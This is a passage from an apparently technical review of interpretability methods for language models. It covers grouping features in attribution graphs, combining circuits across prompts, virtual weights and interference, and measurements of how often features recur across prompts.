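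Ameisen and colleagues leave readers to judge whether their groups are coherent and deliberately don't score their hand-drawn diagrams, though such diagrams can be scored. Birardi and Paulo (2026), in *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, give scores for a hand-labelled Neuronpedia graph of "The capital of the state containing Dallas is" in Gemma-2-2B. Its 21 features, in five groups, have a completeness score of 0.70 and a replacement score of 0.30. The replacement score means that 70% of the influence travels along paths that involve something the diagram leaves out. Readers can't tell from the scores whether the omitted parts are routine or essential.

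### Grouping by responses to other prompts

Birardi and Paulo wanted to replace hand labelling, which can take an experienced researcher about two hours per graph. Their paper is a revised version of *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting*, and the method works as follows:

1. A language model lists the main concepts in the original prompt and writes four or five probe prompts about them, such as "A major city in Texas, USA is Dallas".
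2. A program runs the probes and records where each feature is most active and how concentrated its activity is.
3. Fixed rules give each feature a role and a name.
4. Features with the same role and name form a group. The program leaves out features whose role or name is consistent in less than 60% of the probes.

The rules apply in this order, and the first match determines the role:

| Role | Main condition | Source of the name |
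|---|---|---|
| Detector for one word | Peaks on the same token in at least 80% of probes | That word, such as "Texas" |
| Output promoter | Peaks on words such as "is" or "the", in layer 7 or later | The content word nearby, as in "Say (Austin)" |
| Relationship | Activity spreads over many tokens | The most strongly activating word, as in "(containing) related" |
| Broader concept | Peaks on several content words, or lies in an early layer | The most strongly activating word |

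Using several prompts helps identify what a feature does. For example, one feature is weakly active on the final "is" of the Dallas prompt, so it could be a detector for that word. On the probes, it peaks on "is", "the" and "as", and is by far most active just before "capital". The method therefore names it "Say (capital)".

For the Dallas prompt, the method put 458 of 1,182 features into eight groups, with a completeness score of 0.83 and a replacement score of 0.53. Both scores are higher than the hand-labelled graph's, but the automatic graph contains about 22 times as many features. An earlier write-up, *automated circuit interpretation via probe prompting*, acknowledges that these scores hardly change when the same nodes are grouped differently. The scores measure how much the selected features cover, so they can't show that the groups make sense.

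The swap tests provide better evidence. To change an answer from one state's capital to another's, Birardi and Paulo suppress the groups for the first city, state or capital and activate the corresponding groups for the second. They don't freeze attention patterns. A swap succeeds if the model's continuation contains the first token of the new answer. The control uses random features from outside the relevant groups, with the same number in each layer:

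| Task | Pairs | Labelled groups | Random features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital of a city's state | 2,450 | 72.8% | 0.7% |
| Author of a book character | 90 | 77.8% | 0.0% |
| Founder of a product's company | 132 | 41.7% | 7.6% |
| First name of a painting's artist | 90 | 18.9% | 1.1% |

Another control used the most influential features, adding them until their total influence matched that of the labelled features. It succeeded in 4.2% of the capital swaps and in less than 8% of swaps on every task. The labels therefore carry information beyond the features' influence.

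The success rates are best-case figures because a pair counts as a success if any of seven combinations of concepts works, and other intervention strengths are tried when the default fails. Random features were tested the same way, so the large gap in success rates is still meaningful.

In 49 swaps into Texas, the automatic groups succeeded 40 times and the hand-labelled ones 38 times. This compares only the Texas groups, since the other states' groups were automatic in both cases.

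These tests are better evidence for the concept in each label than for the boundaries between groups. Merging "Texas" with "Say (Texas)" would probably leave the intervention unchanged, because both belong to the same concept. The 2026 paper also doesn't run the swaps with any other automatic grouping method. The earlier write-up compared the method with two kinds of geometric clustering on 172 features from the Michael Jordan prompt, and found that the probe-based groups were more consistent in which token activated their features most. That result was likely from the start, because the method uses those tokens to form the groups.

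Another weakness is that Birardi and Paulo adjusted the thresholds by hand on trial circuits and didn't test how much the groups change when the thresholds vary. The rules also depend on a list of English function words, and the standard version failed to produce valid groups for a French prompt.

### Having a language model do the grouping

*LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (Patel, Zhang and Hu, 2026) takes a simpler approach, using GPT-5 mini, a small OpenAI model, to group the features. The model first describes each feature from five texts that activate it and the words it promotes or suppresses. It then proposes groups from the descriptions of the 50 most influential features, assigns the remaining features in batches of 50, and makes a final pass to merge equivalent groups and drop irrelevant ones. Processing a graph with about 585 features costs roughly 60 cents. The model isn't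 given the features' layers, token positions or edges, so it can't separate the two "green" features unless their descriptions differ.

The researchers compared the results with human work using 15 hand-labelled graphs for Gemma-2-2B. In their feature test, a language model reads a description of a group and must pick which one of ten described features belongs to it. In the text test, it must pick the five of ten texts that activate features in the group. Guessing would score 10% on the feature test and 50% on the text test.

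| Grouping | Feature test | Text test | Groups per graph | Features per group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By people | 66.6% | 81.8% | 6.6 | 4.9 |
| By GPT-5 mini, top 50 features | 80.8% | 81.7% | 7.1 | 4.0 |
| By GPT-5 mini, all features | 93.4% | 83.2% | 8.3 | 26.4 |
| Random | 22.1% | 54.7% | – | – |

The text test shows almost no difference between the groups made by people and those made by the language model. The feature test favours the language model, partly because GPT-5 mini formed its groups from the same descriptions that the test uses. The test also takes its wrong options from ungrouped features. People grouped only about 34 features per graph, so their wrong options probably include many features similar to the grouped ones. The gap is therefore weak evidence that the automatic groups are better.

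A failure on arithmetic shows more clearly that coherent groups can score well without explaining how the model gets its answer. Patel and colleagues applied the method to about 200 addition prompts, where earlier work had found separate routes for a sum's last digit and its approximate size. Only 12 of the 1,885 groups had names that referred to any step of the calculation. Most names referred to digits or symbols in the prompt, or to numbers in general. Yet on 20 of these graphs, the groups scored 87% on the feature test and 70% on the text test.

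The method did much better on 100 questions like the one about Dallas, in which the model has to identify a state or country before naming its capital. It produced a group for the intermediate place in 97 of them. Setting these groups to zero lowered the probability of the correct answer, and doubling their activations raised it. In this test, the researchers knew which concept to look for, and its name was likely to appear in the feature descriptions. Arithmetic features are harder to describe from a few texts. Even Ameisen and colleagues at first thought that a feature for adding numbers ending in 6 and 9 represented sums ending in 5.

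Automatic labels could also help researchers decide which graphs to read. Patel and colleagues labelled 1,000 graphs of Wikipedia sentences, had another language model rate them, and read the ten most promising. They found two of these interesting. In one, the model completed "the highway begins to follow the North" with "Fork", and features for rivers were active although the text hadn't mentioned water. When they let the model continue, it wrote "Fork of the Flathead River". They suggest that the model was planning ahead, but didn't test this with an intervention.

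### How many nodes a person can read

Patel and colleagues pruned more heavily than the default cumulative threshold of 0.8. They used 0.7 for the comparison with human labels, which left about 585 features per graph, and 0.4 for the capital and Wikipedia prompts, which left 40–80 nodes. One of the acronym graphs from Ameisen and colleagues had only 27 nodes at 0.7. The models and prompts differ, and Patel and colleagues used a separate transcoder for each layer, which tends to produce more repeated features. A threshold that gives a readable graph with one dictionary can therefore leave hundreds of nodes with another.

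The results suggest that people can work with a few dozen features arranged in fewer than ten groups. Including all features instead of the top 50 raised the average number of groups only from 7.1 to 8.3, because most of the extra features joined existing groups. If the grouping is reliable, a diagram can include many more features without becoming much harder to read. The main benefit of heavy pruning would then be to reduce the cost of describing features, from about 60 cents per graph to 5.

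However, even pruning from 0.8 to 0.7 noticeably lowered the completeness score on the acronym prompt. At 0.4, the removed nodes hold roughly 60% of the total influence. Grouping can't recover a concept once pruning has removed all its features. In one of the three capital questions where the method found no intermediate place, the pruned graph contained no feature for that place.

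## Combining the graphs of many prompts

Even a well-pruned attribution graph explains only one output on one prompt. To describe how a model usually does a task, researchers build a dataset-level graph from effects measured on many prompts. They need a rule for deciding whether to keep each feature based on its effects across all those prompts, and the choice of rule can change the graph completely.

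### Three rules

Suppose a feature has effects $x_1, \dots, x_n$ on *n* prompts. Marks and colleagues average these, signs included, before applying their threshold.

Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, count prompts instead. They find a separate circuit $C_i$ for each prompt, made of the top *K*% of nodes by score, and keep the nodes that appear in at least a share *P* of these circuits:

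$$S_P = \Big\{ c : \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \mathbb{1}[c \in C_i] \ge P \Big\}$$

This is a consensus set over prompts, whereas *CIRCUS* forms a consensus over pruning settings. Li and Subramani used 1,000 prompts per task. Their nodes were attention heads, MLPs and neurons, but the formula works equally well for features.

A power mean raises each absolute effect to a power ρ, averages the results and then undoes the power:

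$$M_\rho = \Big(\frac{1}{n}\sum_i |x_i|^\rho\Big)^{1/\rho}$$

Friedman and Song (2026), in *Circuit-Diff*, offer this with exponents of 1/2 and 2. Three made-up features on ten prompts show how the rules differ:

| Feature | Effects on ten prompts | Mean | Survival at a 0.1 threshold | Power mean, ρ = 1/2 | Power mean, ρ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.12 on all ten | 0.12 | 100% | 0.12 | 0.12 |
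| B | 0.9 on one, 0 on the rest | 0.09 | 10% | 0.009 | 0.28 |
| C | +0.5 on five, −0.5 on five | 0 | 100% | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The mean estimates how much the output measure would change, on average, if a researcher intervened on the feature in every prompt. C's mean is zero, although C matters on all ten prompts. The survival share measures how often a feature matters, but it is 100% for both A and C, even though C's effects are four times as large.

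The power mean ignores sign, and its exponent $\rho$ sets how much a rare strong effect counts. If a feature has an effect of size *x* on a share *s* of the prompts and none on the rest, its power mean is $x \, s^{1/\rho}$. For B, *s* is 0.1, so the factor $s^{1/\rho}$ is 0.01 when $\rho$ is 1/2 and about 0.32 when $\rho$ is 2. B therefore ranks far below A when $\rho$ is 1/2 and well above A when $\rho$ is 2.

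C's effects can also cancel because of how a researcher defines the output measure. Suppose the measure is always log *P*("are") − log *P*("is"), half the prompt pairs go from a singular subject to a plural one, and the other half do the reverse. A plural-noun feature then has a positive effect on the first half and a negative effect on the second, and the mean can be zero. Marks and colleagues avoid this in their agreement circuits by comparing the verb form that is correct for the contrasting input with the one correct for the original. The feature's effect is then positive on both halves.

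### Pooling different wordings of one fact

To find the features that carry a particular fact, Friedman and Song edit a model's weights so that, for example, it places the Eiffel Tower in Rome instead of Paris. They build attribution graphs for the same prompt before and after the edit, and score each feature node by how much its activation and its influence on the answer change.

A score from one prompt may depend on the wording, so their software can combine several rephrasings of the fact:

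1. Within each prompt, add up a feature's scores at all tokens.
2. Divide the total by that prompt's median score.
3. Discard the feature if its activation rises after the edit on some prompts and falls on others.
4. Combine the remaining scores with a power mean. Friedman and Song call the result BREADTH when the exponent is 1/2 and PEAK when it is 2.

Dividing by the median stops one prompt from dominating. Suppose a feature scores 0.4 on a prompt where the median is 0.1, and 0.04 on another where the median is 0.01. Both scores become 4. Without this step, the first prompt would count ten times as much as the second. But the median depends on how many weak features the graph contains, so pruning a graph beforehand would change the remaining features' scores.

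Discarding features with an inconsistent direction would remove a feature like C, but it can also remove good features. If measurement noise gives a feature the wrong direction on 5% of prompts, the chance that it has the same direction on all ten prompts is about 60%, and on twenty it is about 36%. Adding rephrasings therefore makes the filter stricter, although they are meant to reduce noise. Allowing a small share of exceptions would avoid this problem.

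Friedman and Song released this tool without evaluating it, so there is no evidence yet on whether BREADTH or PEAK finds more useful features. Their intervention tests used scores from single prompts.

A feature that recurs across different facts can be less informative than one that recurs across different wordings of the same fact. Friedman and Song counted how often each feature ranked in the top 15 on either side of 25 edits. A feature that promotes French words appeared in four edits, all about French facts. Another appeared in 12 edits on unrelated subjects and had no clear interpretation. They suspect it responds to the editing procedure and recommend discounting features like it.

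Ameisen and colleagues suggest a similar approach for attribution graphs, in which features present in every prompt of a related family are ignored. This could remove the "boring" features that their hand-drawn diagrams omit, and leave the ones that distinguish one prompt from another. A consensus set would keep exactly the features that this procedure removes, so it is better suited to finding what a task always requires, while removing them is better suited to finding what determines a particular answer.

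### Averaging before or after thresholding

With a threshold of 0.1, averaging first keeps only A from the earlier table. Thresholding each prompt first and keeping features that survive on at least half of them gives A and C. A researcher could also threshold each prompt, set the removed effects to zero, average what is left and apply the threshold again. Two more features, D and E, show that all three procedures can disagree:

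| Feature | Effects on ten prompts | Average, then threshold | Threshold, then keep if on half | Threshold, average, threshold again |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.12 on all ten | 0.12, kept | 100%, kept | 0.12, kept |
| B | 0.9 on one | 0.09, removed | 10%, removed | 0.09, removed |
| C | +0.5 on five, −0.5 on five | 0, removed | 100%, kept | 0, removed |
| D | 0.3 on four | 0.12, kept | 40%, removed | 0.12, kept |
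| E | +0.35 on three, −0.08 on seven | 0.049, removed | 30%, removed | 0.105, kept |

The last procedure keeps E because the first threshold deletes E's seven small negative effects but leaves the three large positive ones, which more than doubles E's average. Averaging pruned graphs can therefore exaggerate an effect or even create one.

Apart from ties, a feature survives on at least half the prompts exactly when its median absolute effect reaches the threshold. Choosing between averaging first and requiring survival on half the prompts is therefore much like choosing between a mean and a median. D's four strong effects affect its mean but not its median. When *P* is 90%, the rule compares the threshold with the effect size that the feature reaches on nine prompts out of ten, and when *P* is 100%, with the feature's weakest effect.

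Averaging first helps when the effect estimates are noisy. If each estimate has a random error of about 0.1, the average over 100 prompts has an error of about 0.01. A researcher could then reliably detect a consistent effect of 0.05 by lowering the threshold for the average. Lowering the threshold for single prompts to 0.05 would let through many features whose measured effects were only noise.

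Thresholding each prompt's graph before combining them helps when prompts differ in scale. Li and Subramani take the same number of nodes from every prompt, so a prompt on which the model has a very strong preference counts no more than any other. With a plain mean, a few such prompts can determine most of the graph.

The size of the consensus set depends on how much the circuits overlap as well as on the percentages in their rule. With *K* = 10% and *P* = 50%, the set can contain up to 20% of the model's nodes, because each node in it has to appear in only half of the circuits. The set can also be empty if the circuits have little in common.

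Near-duplicate features cause problems under any of these rules. Suppose five features all promote the word "during", and each has an effect of 0.4 on a different fifth of the prompts. Each has a mean effect of 0.08 and a survival share of 20%, so a threshold of 0.1 removes all five. Grouping them into one supernode before combining the prompts gives a mean effect of 0.4 and a survival share of 100%.

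### Why edges are harder to combine than nodes

An edge can appear only on prompts where both its nodes appear. Suppose two features each survive on 70% of the prompts. They may appear together on as few as 40%, or on 49% if they appear independently. A consensus rule that requires presence on at least half of the prompts would then keep both features but remove the edge between them. Li and Subramani avoid this by applying their rule only to nodes and keeping all the model's connections between the nodes that pass. The resulting circuit therefore doesn't show which of these connections the model used.

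The strength of an edge between two features can change from prompt to prompt, even when both features are active on every prompt. According to Ameisen and colleagues, an edge in an attribution graph combines two kinds of direct connection from the source to the target, one through the residual stream alone and one through attention heads. The strength of the first is the source's activation times a fixed weight. The strength of the second also depends on how the heads distribute their attention on that prompt.

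For example, suppose two features are active on the same token. Each unit of the source adds 0.1 to the target through the residual stream. An attention head adds up to 0.5 more, in proportion to how much it attends to that token:

| Prompt | Source activation | Attention to the token | Through the residual stream | Through attention | Edge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
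| 2 | 6 | 0 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 |

The average edge is 0.8. It gives no indication that attention supplied most of the effect on one prompt and none on the other.

Averaging can also join edges from different prompts into a path that no prompt contains, just as merging positions can join edges from different tokens. Suppose on half the prompts feature *p* contributes 0.6 to feature *q*, but *q* doesn't affect the output. On the other half, *q* contributes 0.6 to the output but gets no input from *p*. In the averaged attribution graph, both edges have weight 0.3, so *p* appears to reach the output through *q*.

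This example couldn't arise in the circuits of Marks and colleagues, because they measure an edge by its effect on the output, so the edge from *p* to *q* scores zero if *q* has no effect on the output. But they would still get a false path if *q* passed on *p*'s signal by one route on some prompts and another feature's signal by a different route on others.

### When the average describes no single prompt

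Li and Subramani argue that if the circuits for individual prompts have little in common, the combined circuit is too noisy to describe the task. A combined circuit can also be misleading when the prompts fall into a few groups that each have their own clear circuit. Marks and colleagues found two examples when they collected behaviours automatically instead of writing prompts for a chosen task.

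"Sparse Feature Circuits" searched a large collection of text for words that Pythia-70M predicted correctly with high confidence, above about 74% or 90% depending on the experiment. It excluded cases where the model could repeat a pair of tokens from earlier in the text. It then clustered the remaining cases by information about the model's internal state and built one circuit per cluster by averaging effects over the cluster's texts. This produced thousands of circuits without anyone specifying a task.

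In cluster 382, the model continues number sequences. The circuit includes general succession features, which help the model increment many different numbers and letters. It also includes narrow induction features, which detect a repeated pattern around one specific token. For instance, when "Chapter" appears again after "Chapter 1", "Chapter 2" and "Chapter 3", a narrow feature detects that "3" followed the previous "Chapter". Together with a succession feature, it leads the model to predict "4". The most active feature in the circuit's final layer specifically turns 3 into 4.

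A feature that recognizes "3" in this pattern is unlikely to help with a list that has reached 7. It may be in the circuit because many texts in the cluster had reached 3. Marks and colleagues used a node threshold of 0.4 for this circuit, so a feature that mattered on only a tenth of the texts would need an average effect of more than 4 on those texts to be included. An effect of 4 on their output measure changes the probability of the correct word by a factor of about 55. Narrow features for less common numbers could easily miss the threshold, and a reader might wrongly conclude that the model treats 3 as a special case.

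In cluster 475, the model predicts "to" before a verb. The circuit first detects words such as "remember" and "require", then divides into two routes. One route detects verbs, participles and adjectives that "to" can follow directly, as in "They were excited to". The other detects objects that can come between the verb and "to", as in "They asked us to". Both routes affect the output in the last layer without fully merging.

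The example sentences suggest that the routes are largely alternatives, each suited to a different sentence structure, although a reader could take the graph to mean that the model combines two pieces of evidence whenever it predicts "to". Whether both routes appear also depends on the mix of texts. Suppose a feature on each route has an effect of 0.6 on sentences with the matching structure and none on the others. With equal numbers of the two structures, both features average 0.3 and pass the 0.25 threshold that Marks and colleagues used. With a 70:30 mix, the averages are 0.42 and 0.18, and the less common route disappears from the graph.

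### Splitting the prompts first

One remedy is to separate the prompts into groups and make a graph for each. For cluster 475, a researcher could sort the texts by whether an object comes just before "to". Sorting them requires only the text, but the researcher has to know which difference matters, and here that became clear only after someone had read the combined circuit.

Marks and colleagues tried splitting texts into groups automatically, using several kinds of information, including the model's activations, the activations of SAE features, those features' effects on the correct prediction, and the gradients of the loss with respect to the model's weights. Using activations can group texts that share a subject even if the subject has nothing to do with the prediction. Using effects is closer to what a circuit describes, because it treats two texts as similar when the same features matter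 to the prediction in both.

For most of these methods, they calculated the cosine *c* between each pair of texts' vectors and converted it into a similarity between 0 and 1:

$$\text{similarity} = 1 - \frac{\arccos c}{\pi}$$

Suppose each text has a vector of two feature effects. Two texts with effects of (0.6, 0) and (0.06, 0) have a similarity of 1, because only the vector's direction counts. Texts with (0.6, 0) and (0, 0.6), which rely on different features, have a similarity of 0.5. Texts with (0.6, 0) and (−0.6, 0) have a similarity of 0, so for a feature like C, this method would tend to separate the two halves of the prompts.

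Clustering doesn't guarantee that each group has a single mechanism. Clusters 382 and 475 themselves came from splitting a larger set of texts. Using more clusters would make each one more uniform, but the averages would be noisier because each cluster would have fewer texts. Marks and colleagues describe evaluating these clusters and circuits as an important open problem.

Splitting prompts by effect can also create differences out of noise. Suppose a feature has no real effect, but its estimates have random errors with a standard deviation of 0.15. If a researcher puts the prompts with positive estimates in one group and those with negative estimates in another, the group averages will be about +0.12 and −0.12, and both will pass a threshold of 0.1 in absolute value. The researcher can check a split by measuring the effects again on new prompts, grouped by their wording or some other property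 that doesn't depend on the new measurements.

### Reading weights that don't depend on the prompt

Instead of combining graphs, a researcher can start from the fixed weights that connect features on every prompt. Ameisen and colleagues calculate these "virtual weights" for a cross-layer transcoder. The weight from a source feature *s* to a target feature *t* is the inner product of the vectors that *s* writes, added up over layers, and the vector that activates *t*:

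$$V_{st} = \Big\langle \sum_{\ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{s,\ell},\; W_{\text{enc}}^{t} \Big\rangle$$

The sum covers the layers from the source's layer through the one before the target's. Suppose the source writes (0.5, 0) at one layer and (0.3, 0.4) at the next, and the target's vector is (1, 0.5). The source's vectors add up to (0.8, 0.4), so the weight is 0.8 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 1.0. If the source has an activation of 3, it contributes 3 to the target's input through the residual stream, whatever the rest of the prompt contains. The weight does not include any contribution that passes through attention.

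Ameisen and colleagues applied this to addition. They ran the model on all 10,000 prompts of the form "calc: a+b=" with a and b from 0 to 99, kept the features active on at least 10 of them, and read the weights between those features. For their smaller model, this gave 2,931 features. Most of the connections made sense once they plotted which sums activated each feature. For example, features that promote numbers ending in 5 receive input from features for 6 + 9 and for 7 + 8.

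The requirement of 10 prompts in 10,000 is 0.1%, much lower than the usual share for a consensus set. A low requirement is needed because the features that do the calculation are specialized. For example, only 200 of the 10,000 prompts add a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9, counting both orders. A feature for this combination would have a survival share of about 2%, so a rule requiring half of the prompts would remove it. The low requirement still excludes features active on only a few sums.

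The graph also shows why the model needs these specialized features. A feature's input is the sum of a contribution from each number. Suppose a feature that detects a total of 5 is active on both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, so both inputs exceed its activation threshold. The inputs for 1 + 3 and 2 + 4 are made of the same four contributions, paired differently. Together they add up to the same amount, so at least one of them must also exceed the threshold, and the feature would wrongly be active on a total of 4 or 6. The model therefore can't compute a general feature for the sum directly from the two numbers. It first uses features for particular combinations, such as 6 + 9, which then activate features for the sum. A graph of one addition problem shows one such chain, while the weights show how the chains for different problems share features.

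### The interference problem

Fixed weights are much harder to interpret when they aren't restricted to a narrow task. Ameisen and colleagues found that many of the strongest connections of a feature that promotes the names of games led to features with no clear relation to games. They attribute this to interference. The model has far more features than its activation vectors have dimensions, so the features' vectors can't all be at right angles. As a result, nearly every pair of features has some weight between them, including pairs that are never active together.

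A rough calculation shows how serious this can be. Suppose the vectors have length 1 and point in random directions in 1,000 dimensions. The accidental weights between them then have a standard deviation of about 0.03. If a feature has one real connection with a weight of 0.1 and there are 10 million other features, about 8,000 accidental connections will be stronger. With 2,931 features, only about two will be stronger. Real features don't point in random directions, but the calculation suggests why keeping only the features relevant to addition made the weights readable.

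Deleting small weights doesn't solve the problem. In *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) trained tiny networks to imitate larger ones with known connections. In their more realistic version, real and accidental weights overlapped in size. They suggest in this informal note that interference may be the main obstacle to understanding a model's circuits across all prompts. Avoiding interference was a major reason for studying single-prompt graphs.

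A different remedy is to weight each connection by how often the two features are active together. Ameisen and colleagues use two formulas for a source *i* and a target *j* with activations $a_i$ and $a_j$:

$$V^{\text{ERA}}_{ij} = \mathbb{E}\big[\mathbb{1}(a_j > 0)\, a_i\big]\, V_{ij} \qquad\qquad V^{\text{TWERA}}_{ij} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[a_j a_i]}{\mathbb{E}[a_j]}\, V_{ij}$$

ERA, or expected residual attribution, is the source's average contribution over all tokens, with the contribution counted as zero where the target is inactive. TWERA, the target-weighted version, gives more weight to tokens where the target is strongly active. Suppose the target has an activation of 1 on 1% of tokens and 0 on the rest. One source has a weight of 0.5 but is never active when the target is, so its ERA and TWERA are both zero. Another source has a weight of 0.1 and an activation of 5 on half of the tokens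 where the target is active. Its ERA is 0.01 × 0.5 × 5 × 0.1 = 0.0025, and its TWERA is 0.5 × 5 × 0.1 = 0.25.

With TWERA, many more of the game feature's top connections made sense. However, TWERA reintroduces averaging over prompts, and Ameisen and colleagues compare ERA to averaging the attribution graphs of many tokens. Some connections with extremely small weights also got high TWERA scores because the two features were often active together. If one feature always prevents another from activating, the two are never active together, so ERA and TWERA both give their connection a score of zero, however important it is.

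*Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) measured what individual weights do in a one-layer model. To complete the word "ACETYLCHOLINE", this model has to predict "E" after "IN". The largest direct weight from "IN" to a next token is to "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data, so that weight can only make predictions worse. When the researchers ranked the weights from "IN" by their estimated effect on the model's output probabilities, "utions" dropped far down the list and "E" rose to second place.

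Turner and colleagues also found that removing the 70% of weights with the smallest effects raised the model's loss by only about 0.01, and removing 85% raised it by 0.07. But writing out every connection between tokens, positions, features and outputs had expanded the model from 2.9 million weights to about 331 million, so the remaining 15% is still about 50 million weights. In a random sample, nearly half of all the weights improved the model's predictions on average, so a better way of detecting interference probably wouldn't make the graph small enough to read. Turner and colleagues think a sparser description would require different basic units from the tokens and features they used.

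## Whether the same features recur from prompt to prompt

A dataset-level graph is based on the assumption that prompts for the same task mostly use the same nodes. If they do, a consensus set can describe a mechanism that works on nearly every prompt. Otherwise, the combined graph will be almost empty or show only what the prompts have in common, such as their format. Li and Subramani found that the assumption holds for large units such as attention heads and MLP blocks, but mostly fails for neurons and features.

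### Measuring reuse

Li and Subramani tested five open models with roughly 2–4 billion parameters on six tasks: two-digit addition, evaluating logical expressions, naming the recipient, multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects in a passage, and an easier and a harder set of multiple-choice science questions. For each task, they scored every node on 1,000 prompts, summing over token positions, and kept the top 10% of nodes on each prompt as that prompt's circuit. They then formed the consensus set $S_P$ from these circuits, usually with $P$ at 50%.

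Their reuse measure is the average share of a single prompt's circuit $C_i$ that belongs to the consensus set:

$$\text{Reuse}@P = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{|S_P \cap C_i|}{|C_i|}$$

Suppose four prompts have circuits of five nodes each:

| Prompt | Circuit | Nodes in the consensus set at 50% | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, B, C, D, E | A, B, C | 60% |
| 2 | A, B, F, G, H | A, B | 40% |
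| 3 | A, C, I, J, K | A, C | 40% |
| 4 | A, L, M, N, O | A | 20% |

A appears in all four circuits, and B and C each appear in two, so these three form the consensus set and reuse is 40%. If a node had to appear in at least three of the four circuits, only A would qualify and reuse would fall to 20%.

With 1,000 prompts, reuse would be zero if the circuits were random. Each node would appear in about 100 of them and none would come close to 500. Any reuse above zero therefore shows some regularity. The median values across models and tasks were:

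| Nodes | Scored with integrated gradients | Scored with relevance patching |
|---|---|---|
| Attention heads and MLP blocks | 88.6% | 78.4% |
| Neurons | 3.9% | 4.5% |

The figure for heads and blocks is high partly because there are so few of them. Gemma-2-2B has 234, including 26 MLP blocks, so the top 10% is 24 nodes. With integrated gradients, almost all of these were MLP blocks. On addition, the average circuit had 23.7 blocks and 0.3 heads. Any two sets of 24 blocks chosen from 26 have at least 22 in common, so reuse could hardly have been low. A block also counts as reused even if two prompts use entirely different neurons among its 9,216.

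### Features recur only slightly more than neurons

Features might have been a good compromise, since they are much smaller than MLP blocks but often have a meaning that neurons lack. Li and Subramani repeated the analysis on Gemma-2-2B with one SAE on the residual stream after each of its 26 layers:

| | Heads and MLP blocks | Neurons | SAE features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nodes in the model | 234 | 239,616 | 425,984 |
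| Nodes kept per prompt | 24 | about 24,000 | about 1,100–3,100 |
| Reuse at 50% | 91–100% on every task | 9.4% on average | 17.3% on average |
| Average size of the consensus set | about 24 | 2,242 | 226 |

Feature reuse was 41% for addition, 29% for the colour questions and 22% for naming the recipient, but only 2–5% for the logical expressions and the science questions. Most of the advantage over neurons comes from addition, where neuron reuse was 4%. Without addition, the averages would be about 12.6% for features and 10.5% for neurons. Requiring a feature to appear on 75% of the prompts reduced reuse to 8.4% or less on every task.

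The consensus sets of features are ten times smaller than those of neurons, but much of this difference comes from the rule for choosing nodes. A feature gets a score only if its activation differs between the original and contrasting prompts. The rule therefore selects 10% of the 10,700–31,100 features with scores on a given prompt, but 10% of all neurons in the model. The single-prompt circuits of features were already about 8 to 22 times smaller than those of neurons.

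These SAEs also missed part of the activations, leaving 6% of the variance in the error terms after the first layer and 53% at the worst layer. Li and Subramani kept the error terms fixed and did not count them as nodes, so a recurring mechanism that the SAEs missed would not affect the reuse figure.

### Low reuse, large effects

A consensus set can make up a small part of each prompt's circuit and still be essential. To test this, Li and Subramani zeroed every node in the consensus set and compared the drop in accuracy with the drop from zeroing a random set of the same size. They then divided the difference by the model's original accuracy. If a model's accuracy is normally 80%, and falls to 70% without the random nodes and 30% without the consensus set, the result is (70 − 30) / 80 = 0.5.

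The average for neurons was 0.49 with integrated gradients and 0.50 with relevance patching, despite their low reuse. For heads and MLP blocks it was 0.56 and 0.11. The most natural explanation is that a small set of neurons is needed for most prompts of a task, while thousands of others handle the content of each prompt. Reuse can then be low even if ablating the small set has a large effect, because reuse only measures how much of the circuit that set makes up.

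For features, the values were 0.57–0.75 on addition, the colour questions and both sets of science questions. But the comparison with random features is probably too easy. The random features needed a score on only one prompt, so many would have been inactive on any given test prompt, and setting an inactive feature to zero does nothing.

Ablating the consensus sets of other tasks is a more demanding comparison. Ablating a task's own set of features removed all of the model's accuracy on addition, and 55–72% of it on the colour and science questions. Ablating another task's set removed 26–31%. Averaged over all six tasks, ablating a task's own set reduced accuracy more than ablating another task's set did. The difference was 28.3% of the original accuracy for features and 29.7% for neurons, so the few features that recur carry information about the task. For heads and MLP blocks the difference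 was −0.2%, so their highly consistent circuits were not specific to any task.

But high reuse can occur without a working mechanism. Li and Subramani followed a smaller model, OLMo-2-1B, through its training, counting a head or MLP block as reused only if it appeared in 95% of circuits. Reuse was highest, at 44–67%, during the first 32 billion tokens of training, when accuracy on addition, the colour questions and the science questions was near chance for most of that period. Reuse then fell to 26% or less on every task for most of the rest of the main training run.

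### Possible reasons for the low reuse

Feature splitting could make reuse look lower than it is, because near-duplicate features may appear on different prompts and each fall short of 50%. To check this, Li and Subramani switched to SAEs with four times as many features on the three tasks with the highest reuse. Reuse stayed the same on two tasks and fell only slightly on addition, although more splitting should have reduced it.

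This makes splitting a less likely explanation but doesn't rule it out. The smaller dictionary may already have split the important features, and the check left out the three tasks where reuse was lowest. A better test would group similar features before counting them. Splitting can't explain the low reuse of neurons, though, because neurons are a fixed part of the model.

The top 10% cut may admit many weak nodes whose ranking is mostly noise, but these are unlikely to be the main cause of the low consistency of neurons and features. Li and Subramani varied the cut from 1% to 30%, and neurons and features remained far less consistent than heads and MLP blocks throughout. Reuse also counts every node equally, so it can understate how much of a circuit's effect comes from recurring nodes. Suppose a circuit has ten nodes, and the two in the consensus set have effects of 0.5 each while the other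 eight have effects of 0.05 each. Reuse is 20%, but the two recurring nodes hold 1.0 / 1.4 = 71% of the total effect. Weighting nodes by their effects would show whether this happens in practice.

The strongest evidence supports a simpler explanation, that prompts for the same task differ in content. In the task of naming the recipient, 256 features appeared on at least half of the prompts. Zeroing all of them left the model's accuracy at 100%, but zeroing each prompt's own top 10% of features lowered the log-probability of the correct name by 12 to 20, dividing its probability by at least 160,000. Li and Subramani conclude that the recurring features represent the sentence template, and that the features that select the name differ between prompts.

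This is a serious problem for a dataset-level graph, because a reader might mistake the hundreds of features that recur reliably for the mechanism, although the model can do without them. The features missing from the graph may still play the same role as one another on different prompts. If a feature for "Mary" matters on one prompt and a feature for "John" on another, a graph could represent both as "the recipient's name", but a rule that counts how often each feature recurs would discard both.

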